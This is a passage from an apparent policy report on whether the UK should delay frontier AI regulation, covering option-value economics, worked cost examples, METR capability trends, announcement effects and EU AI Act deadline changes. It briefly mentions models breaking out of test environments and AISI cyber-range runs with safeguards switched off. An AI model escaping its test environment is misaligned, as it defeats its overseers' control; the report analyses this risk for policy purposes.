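| Control of the review | They accept outsiders and publish the terms | They keep the review close and its terms vague | The taskforce reports to the prime minister and appears to have no published terms |
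| Timing of announcements | They follow new evidence | They follow bad headlines | The cyberattack and AISI's letter came within days of each other |

No single sign is decisive. The reasons may have changed because Narayan took over the AI brief only in September 2025. A government in a hurry can also produce a weak review. The missing consultation is harder to excuse, because ministers had said it would help them decide.

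Burnham's announcements of 30 November could have been a response to new evidence, political pressure or both. He had new evidence from AISI, and he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK. But Politico, as quoted by The Week, judged that Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue". His next steps should be easier to interpret, because ministers will have a text to consult on once AISI publishes its draft standards. If they still don't open a consultation, they will find it harder to say that they are refining their proposals.

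## When is it rational to wait for more evidence?

A government can have poor motives for waiting and still be right to wait, because whether a delay is justified depends on the harm it does and what people learn from it. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, often for dams, forests and factories, and found that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is hard to undo and better information is on the way. This supports deferring rules on frontier AI, but less than it first appears to, because the spread of a technology can also be hard to undo.

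### Option value

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now, or wait ten years and then decide. Building the dam would destroy the valley permanently. By waiting, the government loses ten years of electricity, but it may learn that the valley is worth more than anyone thought, and if not it can still build. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and showed that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing development, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

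Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Environmental economists often call this "quasi-option value", which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Like the holder of a financial option, a company that could build a factory may invest but doesn't have to. Once it builds, it loses the chance to wait for news about prices or demand. It should therefore build only if the expected return covers both the cost of the factory and the value of that lost chance. The two ideas developed in separate fields, but both depend on uncertainty and irreversibility. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how they are related.

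The reasoning carries over to regulation if a new rule has a sunk cost, meaning one that nobody can recover. Companies may spend heavily on compliance or move a laboratory abroad, and officials may spend years setting up a regulator. A government that waits can avoid these losses if researchers then find that the technology is harmless.

This argument is much weaker without sunk costs, because the government could introduce the rule and drop it later. A duty to report incidents depends little on further evidence and is fairly cheap to introduce and repeal, so the case for delaying it is weak.

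### Irreversible rules and irreversible harm

Arrow and Fisher's planner waits by leaving the valley undeveloped. When a government defers AI rules, however, developers go on building and releasing models during the review, as if work on the dam continued during the inquiry. The option value in the 1974 paper comes from holding back development, so anyone who cites it in favour of deferring a rule has to show that the rule would be harder to undo than the harm.

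Waiting for more evidence is sometimes rational, because the effects of regulation can be hard to reverse. A legislature can repeal a law, but this takes time, and companies that have paid to comply may defend the law because it burdens smaller rivals. A data centre that has moved to another country may not come back. The OECD notes more generally that both policy costs and losses of benefits may be irreversible.

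Some AI harms are permanent. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy, and no government can recall those copies. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI's reporting, says open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that he expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027. A rule on releasing such models would do little if it came after the first release.

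Whether waiting is rational also depends on where the evidence comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge arrives with time, whatever the planner decides. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is only partly true of frontier AI. AISI and university researchers will learn more as time passes, but disclosure rules like California's also produce evidence, so postponing them slows learning.

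David Collingridge described a wider version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, because that was the problem people could see.

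Both sides can use what is often called Collingridge's dilemma. A minister who wants to wait can say that early rules will address minor problems and miss the real one. Campaigners can reply that if a government waits for clear evidence, the technology will be too entrenched to control. Collingridge preferred to make decisions early, keep them easy to correct and monitor them closely. For AI, this approach favours cheap rules with expiry dates over both a permanent licensing system and an open-ended review.

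### A model of learning about a dangerous technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use a mathematical model to study how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous.

In the model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one whose output grows faster. A disaster may occur, after which the new technology does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage rises with the technology's capability. Society becomes more optimistic the longer it goes without a disaster.

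In the main case, where the damage would exceed the new technology's output, a sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It multiplies the current probability of a disaster (μ), the rate at which one would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η) by the value of the lost output and the damage (δ). The discount rate ρ makes future losses count for less, while the growth rates g_N and g_O make them larger.

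The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. More surprisingly, when potential damage is large, faster growth of the new technology eventually calls for slower adoption. This is because future damage is discounted at ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the new technology's growth rate. With the paper's discount rate of 4%, the difference is 1.4 percentage points if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and 0.2 points if it grows at 3.8%, so future damage weighs seven times as heavily at the faster rate. When potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

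In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years with slow growth and almost 60 with fast growth. These times shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The faster growth rate is very close to the discount rate, which accounts for much of the difference, and the model doesn't work if growth exceeds 4%, as some people expect from AI. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values.

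Using their equation for learning and their figures, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one from 20% to only about 19%, and even 20 such years lower it to about 8%. Ministers therefore learn very little by watching for accidents, and a review has to produce better evidence than that to justify the delay.

The model supports delaying risky uses of a technology while people learn about it, which is nearly the opposite of delaying regulation. Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes can slow them down, and so can a temporary ban in the sectors with the most potential for harm.

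Acemoglu and Lensman assume, however, that society learns at the same rate no matter how widely it uses the technology, which favours caution. They accept that early use might teach people more, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues for small-scale experiments over a pause because they can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. That seems right for a chatbot in a few schools, but it is less clear how to keep an experiment small when the model can break out of its test environment.

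### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how much the case for waiting depends on each condition. Suppose a rule would cost 40, in any unit of money, and prevent all harm once it applied. There is a 30% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it will cause 20 in harm during the review and 180 afterwards. The review costs nothing, the reviewers always get the right answer, and the government always acts on it.

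- Acting now costs 40, whether or not the technology is dangerous.
- Never acting costs 0.3 × (20 + 180) = 60 on average.
- Waiting costs 0.3 × (20 + 40) = 18 on average, because the government pays for the rule only if the reviewers find danger.

Waiting is better than acting now by 22. It spares the government an unnecessary rule in seven cases out of ten, which is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average, but it allows 0.3 × 20 = 6 of expected harm during the review. Acting now would be better if the harm during the review, here 20, exceeded about 93.

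This assumes that none of the rule's cost can be recovered. If the government could repeal the rule after a finding of safety and recover 30 of the 40, acting now would cost only 19 on average. Waiting would then be the worse choice once the harm during the review exceeded about 23. Delay is therefore much harder to justify when most of a rule's cost can be recovered.

The case for waiting also depends on whether the government acts on what the review finds. Suppose the harm during the review is again 20 and the sunk cost is again 40, but ministers sometimes do nothing after a finding of danger. Each time they do nothing, society suffers 180 of later harm to avoid a rule costing 40. If ministers impose the rule after a share f of such findings, waiting costs 60 − 42f on average, which is more than the cost of acting now if f is below about 48%. A government's record of acting on past reviews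 therefore affects whether it is rational to wait for another.

An interim measure can justify waiting even when the harm during the review would otherwise be high. Suppose the measure costs 5 and prevents 60% of that harm. If the harm would otherwise be 100, waiting with the measure costs 5 + 0.3 × (40 + 40) = 29. Waiting without it costs 42, slightly more than acting now. The measure reduces the cost of waiting only if the harm would otherwise be above about 28. At the original harm of 20, it would raise the cost from 18 to 19.4.

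| Case | Act now | Never act | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 60 | 18 |
| Government can recover 30 of the rule's cost | 19 | 60 | 18 |
| Government acts on half of the findings of danger | 40 | 60 | 39 |
| Harm during the review is 100 | 40 | 84 | 42 |
| The same, with the interim measure while waiting | 40 | 84 | 29 |

Even with the interim measure, ministers would still need to act afterwards. In the last case, waiting would beat acting now only if they imposed the rule at least 74% of the time when the review found danger. If the measure made them feel that the problem was under control and they neglected the review, they could easily lose what they had gained.

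### Reviews and the speed of AI progress

The harm during a review depends on how long the review lasts and how capable the models become in the meantime. The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

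In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations, which include much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months on the original plot and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In September, Narayan cited AISI's doubling time of five months for cyber tasks.

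The table applies these rates to reviews of different lengths. Each number is how many times longer the tasks would be at the end of the review than at the start.

| Review | Length | Doubling every 196.5 days | Every 5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's rapid review | About 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| Washington's Super Intelligence Force | 120 days | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
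| Average New Zealand government inquiry | 10 months | 2.9 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Average completed British public inquiry | 3 years | 48 | 150 | 510 |

The bottom row assumes that the trend will last for three more years, so readers shouldn't take it literally. The rows for shorter reviews are more informative. The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a seven-week review, but over ten months it makes the difference between a threefold increase and a nearly sixfold one.

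The doubling times have held up fairly well under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the blogger could not test for.

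A doubling in time horizon is harder to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the figures are least reliable for the newest models.

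Most of METR's original tasks are software tasks whose results a computer can check. Its November update added some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on those. For example, METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He relies partly on OpenAI's internal data. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

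Those figures support Naam's first point, since the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. But by October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at that modest level of reliability had at least roughly doubled within seven months. Naam's claim of much slower growth could also be true, because it concerns tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. A minister worried about attackers may still care more about the lower level of reliability, because attackers can try repeatedly.

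Progress can also overtake the tests that reviews rely on. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the test took five months to build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow.

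The result has important limits. Help Net Security notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The same advice would apply to a government review that took evidence in 2025 and reported in 2027.

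Longer tasks don't translate directly into more harm, because defenders get better tools too. If they did, harm in the invented example might double every four months. Suppose a dangerous technology did 20 of harm in the first four months of a review, 40 in the next four and 80 in the last four. The average loss from waiting would then be 18 for a four-month review, 30 for an eight-month one and 54 for a year-long one. Acting now would still mean a loss of 40, so the government should accept the eight-month review and refuse the year-long one.

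### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the rule works, but early rules often have flaws. If a rule adopted now prevented only 60% of the harm, acting now would cost 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 64, which is worse than never acting. This is the best argument for a review that helps officials write the rule. But delay can also weaken the rule, as it did in California. If the rule adopted after the review prevented only 60% of the later harm, waiting would cost 39.6 and lose nearly all of its advantage.

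No real review is perfect either. If reviewers detected 80% of real dangers and the government acted on 60% of those findings, it would adopt the rule in only 48% of dangerous cases. At about that rate, waiting stops being worthwhile. Reviewers may also raise false alarms. If they did so for 10% of safe technologies and the government believed them, the average loss from waiting would rise by 2.8.

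METR's study of Anthropic illustrates how hard it is to get a clear answer. Over 11 weeks, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Few governments could expect better access, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check it. Some evidence may also arrive too late for any reviewer, as AISI warned about recursive self-improvement in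 its November letter.

The probability of 0.3 is the most doubtful number, because nobody can measure the chance that a technology without close precedents will prove disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. An estimate made this way is reasonable for illustrating a model but is a weak basis for a law.

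How much this matters depends on the other numbers. If the harm during the review is 20, waiting is better than acting now at any probability below two-thirds, so ministers don't need a precise estimate. If the harm is 100, waiting alone is better only below about 29%, and no expert can reliably tell 28% from 30%. The interim measure makes the choice much less sensitive to the estimate. Waiting with the measure in place is the best option at any probability between about 8% and 44%, so ministers who disagreed widely about the danger could still agree to adopt it.

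## What changes when a government announces early?

Companies often react to news of a law before it takes effect. They may prepare for it, lobby against it or hurry to finish whatever it will forbid. These early reactions are called announcement effects. A government waiting for a review therefore still influences companies through what it announces and what it leaves them to guess.

### Announce, promise or stay silent

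A government reviewing whether developers should have to submit frontier models for testing before release could announce now that testing will become compulsory in January 2028. Developers could then hire staff and build the tests into their schedules, which would make the rule cheaper to follow. They could also lobby over the details, release models before the deadline, or plan to leave the country's market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, treats departure as a real risk if Britain demands more than companies already do. It recommends aligning British rules with developers' existing safety commitments and with EU requirements. A company that already met those would save little by leaving.

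Alternatively, the government could make a conditional commitment, such as a promise to introduce compulsory testing if any developer refuses to give AISI a model to test. Developers would have a reason to keep cooperating, and ministers would need to legislate only if cooperation failed. But a company might do just enough to avoid triggering the law, for example by handing over its model the day before release, too late for much testing. A badly chosen condition could make things worse. If the law depended on the number of reported incidents, companies would have a reason to report fewer. One reckless company could also trigger the law for the whole industry, so the careful ones might press it to behave or might decide that their own restraint was pointless.

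If the government says nothing until the review ends, it can still choose its policy in light of the findings, and it sets no date that companies might rush to beat. Companies will still form expectations from manifestos, leaks and conversations with officials. Those that often meet ministers will probably guess better than small firms that don't. A company that expects a strict law may prepare for it or rush to act before it takes effect, while one that expects no law will do neither. All of them can try to persuade the reviewers in the meantime.

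### How a threat of law can produce restraint

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled why a company might restrain itself to avoid a law. Campaigning for regulation takes time and money, so citizens do it only if the law would improve things enough to justify the effort. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily restraining themselves just enough that it isn't worth starting.

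Suppose, for example, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 70 better off. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 75, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid the law, and the public gets 75 instead of 70. But if the campaign would cost 90, the threat of a law is weaker, and companies need to offer only a little more than 10 to prevent the campaign.

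Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a stronger threat led companies to cut their releases. But people who join such groups may also boycott polluters, so some companies may have been responding to their customers rather than to the threat of regulation.

The public gains in this example only if the restraint lasts. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it after the campaign ends, but a developer can stop sharing its models with a government in an afternoon, and by then the campaign may be hard to revive.

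### Do developers' access agreements fit this pattern?

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring evaluations of frontier models before release, according to the newsletter AI Central. Foxxe Labs' *Government Pre-Release AI Model Testing* describes how Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release. The companies may have agreed because they feared that evaluation would become compulsory, but the evidence is thin, and they may have had other reasons. If they did fear this, Trump gave them less reason to in June, when he ruled out compulsory licensing.

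Fear of a law explains developers' cooperation less well in Britain. Developers agreed to share models with AISI after its founding in 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was saying that Britain would not rush to regulate. That year OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, although it later opposed California's SB 1047. If fear of a British law had been the main reason for access, access should have shrunk as ministers repeatedly postponed the bill in 2025, but AISI kept testing models. Anthropic's refusals came in 2026, when calls for regulation were growing. Companies also benefit from AISI's testing, because its experts find flaws in their models before attackers do.

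*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may settle for voluntary agreements, in which they give companies technical help and good publicity, when political opposition rules out stronger tools. Earlier research had treated such agreements as a cheap way to head off inefficient regulation. Lyon's explanation seems closer to what happened in Britain, where ministers were reluctant to introduce the bill and already had AISI's voluntary arrangements. A serious bill would help to test the two explanations, because if fear of regulation drives access, companies should start offering more of it as the bill approaches.

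### The rush to beat a rule

An announcement can also bring forward the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. One of the best studies of such behaviour concerns the red-cockaded woodpecker, an American bird that usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage an endangered species' habitat, but only once the species lives on their land. An owner can therefore avoid the restrictions by felling pines before they are old enough to attract the bird. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the timber income lost by housing one colony at between $30,000 and $200,000.

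Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, used data on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that foresters surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot, because more colonies nearby meant a greater risk of restrictions. They then estimated how the number of colonies affected the chance that the owner had cut the trees between the two surveys, controlling for the trees' age, value and species and the quality of the site.

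A typical 50-year-old stand of pines had a 44.1% chance of being cut if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger, on average, than owners near few. Lueck and Michael thought it more likely that a few owners had cut decades early than that everyone had cut slightly early. They roughly estimated that the lost trees could have supported between 25 and 76 colonies.

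The effect is fairly small, since many owners would have cut their trees anyway. It was statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within five. They couldn't tell whether the Act had harmed the woodpecker overall, because the Act also protected trees where the birds already lived. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* reports a similar result for owners near woodpecker habitat.

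However, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in data from the 1990s. In a 1992 draft, officials roughly halved the area of old pine that owners had to protect. From 1995 they also offered "Safe Harbor" agreements, which promised owners no further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds. These changes probably gave owners less reason to cut early, though other causes are possible.

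The study also differs from an announcement because the law already existed, and landowners didn't know whether it would reach them. A newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite offers a closer parallel. In 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months. Seven years later, residents of Boiling Spring Lakes cut down mature pines after officials told them that woodpeckers were nearby, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). Reason is a libertarian magazine unsympathetic to such rules, but the residents' behaviour matches the statistical studies.

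### Would AI developers rush too?

Landowners could rush because felling a tree is quick and a newly planted one takes decades to attract a woodpecker. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes months and a lot of scarce computing power. Developers are also already racing each other, so a legal deadline may not make them train much faster.

Release is easier to bring forward. If a government announced that it would ban the open release of dangerous models in a year's time, a developer could publish its model's weights the next day. Publishing weights can't be undone, and it is the AI decision most like felling a tree. A government could prevent this by making the ban apply from the day of the announcement, as governments sometimes do when they close a tax loophole.

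Rules that exempt older products also encourage early launches. The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to sort job applications. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which a system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment system the day before the duties start can therefore avoid them as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

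The Act treats general-purpose models, which include frontier models, more strictly. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Launching early therefore delays compliance by at most two years, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

If a rule applies only at release, a developer may instead be tempted to keep its best model for internal use, where outsiders would know less about it. There appears to be no study yet of whether AI companies have changed their launch dates to avoid a rule, so the comparison with landowners remains a plausible guess.

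### Why companies may not believe a promise

Companies respond to an announced rule only if they think the government will go through with it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why people may have good reason to doubt that it will. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the defences.

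The government may have been sincere. Refusing to build defences was the best policy when it made the promise, but not once people had moved in. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government announces that from 2028 it will withdraw any model that fails a safety test. By then hospitals and banks may depend on a model that fails, and withdrawing it would hurt them. A developer that foresees this may put more effort into winning customers than into passing the test.

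A threat is also hard to believe when the government has shown that it fears the consequences of carrying it out. When British ministers raised the possibility of regulation in August 2026, companies could reasonably expect a return of the fears that had reportedly delayed the bill in 2025. The US government's threats were no more convincing, given its opposition to state AI laws.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to bind policymakers with rules that are hard to change. An Act of Parliament is more credible than a minister's remark because it is harder to reverse. But a legislature can amend its own laws, as the EU did shortly before some of its most demanding AI duties were due to start.

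### How the EU moved its deadlines

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its provisions due to take effect at different dates over the next three years. An amendment in July 2026 moved some of those dates and added a new ban. The table gives the main changes.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
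| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

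The postponement mainly affected companies that sell or use AI in sensitive settings, a much larger group than frontier developers. It didn't change the duties on those developers, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out.

In July 2025 large technology companies were pressing for a delay, and a European Commission spokesman told them "There is no pause", according to Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025). The duties on general-purpose models started the following month, but on 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The amendment took effect only on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. For just over eight months, companies had to decide whether to keep preparing for a deadline that was still law but would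 probably change.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would oversee and assess them, which made the burden heavier than expected. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities. These were good reasons for a delay, because a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But member states had caused part of the problem. The delay may also have rewarded them for being late, because a state that expects the deadline to move has less reason to hurry, and each late state makes the deadline harder to keep.

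The European Commission first wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. This would have protected companies from having to comply without guidance but left them unsure of the date. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that the final law has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these more easily, but the EU will face the same choice again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

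There is little evidence on how the delay affected firms that had prepared. By the summer of 2026, some had presumably trained staff and documented their systems for the August deadline, 16 months earlier than necessary, while slower rivals had not yet spent the money. Most of that work should still be useful because the Act's core requirements remain, but firms that guessed what the missing standards would require may have to redo some of it.

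*EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns* (Williams, 2025) reports how technology vendors reacted when the Commission proposed the delay. Jane Smith of the software company ThoughtSpot asked whether the rules would return unchanged or in a different form. Nikolas Kairinos, chief executive of RAIDS AI, expected companies to become complacent and then scramble to meet the new deadline. His worry is reasonable, because companies that watched their rivals prepare early for nothing may be slower to take December 2027 seriously. The later start also gives companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that will be largely exempt.

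### What does prolonged uncertainty cost?

A company that doesn't know which rules will apply may put off hiring or building until it does. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis tried to measure this kind of uncertainty with an index. They counted articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation", "Congress" or "White House". The index rose around wars, close presidential elections and disputes over the federal budget. When it rose, companies in sectors that depend heavily on government policy, such as defence and health care, tended to invest less and employ fewer people.

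The index measures what journalists write, which may not match what managers think. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a weak economy can both reduce investment and make policy less predictable. Baker, Bloom and Davis partly addressed this by comparing companies that were more and less exposed to government policy. But their results don't measure how much Britain's missing AI bill or the EU's moving deadline cost anyone. A developer competing to build the best model may care less about uncertain rules than a hospital deciding whether to buy one.

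More direct evidence comes from data protection. Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it left, so the two still have broadly the same law on personal data. Arnal (2025) argues in *AI at Risk in the EU* that the way European authorities apply this law does more harm than the law itself. Member states interpret it in contradictory ways, so companies halt projects. British regulators, by contrast, quickly decided that Meta could train its generative AI. If Arnal is right, a government can reduce the harm a rule does by explaining it sooner, without weakening it.

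### How often did Europe get models late?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

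The dataset contains 68 cases of late or missing models, and GovAI attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Features that used images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text features did. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

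The counts are more reliable than the explanations. GovAI's researchers inferred the likely causes from public sources, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator. The researchers call their attributions tentative, and the study has not had formal peer review.

The study also provides little evidence about rules that governments announce in advance. The GDPR had applied since May 2018, a month before the period began, so most of these delays probably came from doubts about how to apply an existing law to a new technology. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models were in effect for only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026.

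Releases were late or missing more often in the EU than in Britain, which is consistent with Arnal's argument about unclear law. But GovAI thinks EU regulators also enforced the law more aggressively, so the comparison can't separate the effects of legal uncertainty from those of stricter enforcement.

Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, but software developers there could use it from the start. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). That is sensible, particularly for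 a smaller market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without making the world much safer.

GovAI found that delays generally became less common, perhaps because regulators had clarified the law or companies had become better at complying. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in either market. The new obstacles were mostly of other kinds, as developers gave some models only to selected organisations and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models out of Europe.

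## How often do official reviews lead to action, and what makes the difference?

Anyone whom ministers tell to wait for a review has to guess whether the government will act on it. In the invented example of a dangerous technology, waiting stopped being worthwhile if ministers acted on fewer than about half of the findings of danger. How often governments act on real reviews is hard to measure. In one large study of American commissions, about half had at least one important recommendation acted on, which is a generous definition of success. For most British inquiries, nobody has kept a proper count.

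### What becomes of British inquiries

The main British study, the Institute for Government's *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017), covers the 68 inquiries active between 1990 and 2017, which made more than 2,600 recommendations. Shepheard reports in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* that only six of the inquiries received dedicated follow-up from a parliamentary select committee.

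That figure measures scrutiny, so it doesn't mean that governments ignored the other 62. Some inquiries led to large changes. Regulators and companies changed how they ran offshore operations after the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and Parliament passed strict gun laws after the Dunblane school shooting inquiry.

For most recommendations, Shepheard finds no good account of whether anyone carried them out. Failures to act tend to come to light only when something else goes wrong. For example, in 1988 the inquiry into a fire at King's Cross underground station recommended better radio communication between transport and emergency workers. The inquest into the London bombings of July 2005 noted that nobody had acted on this recommendation.

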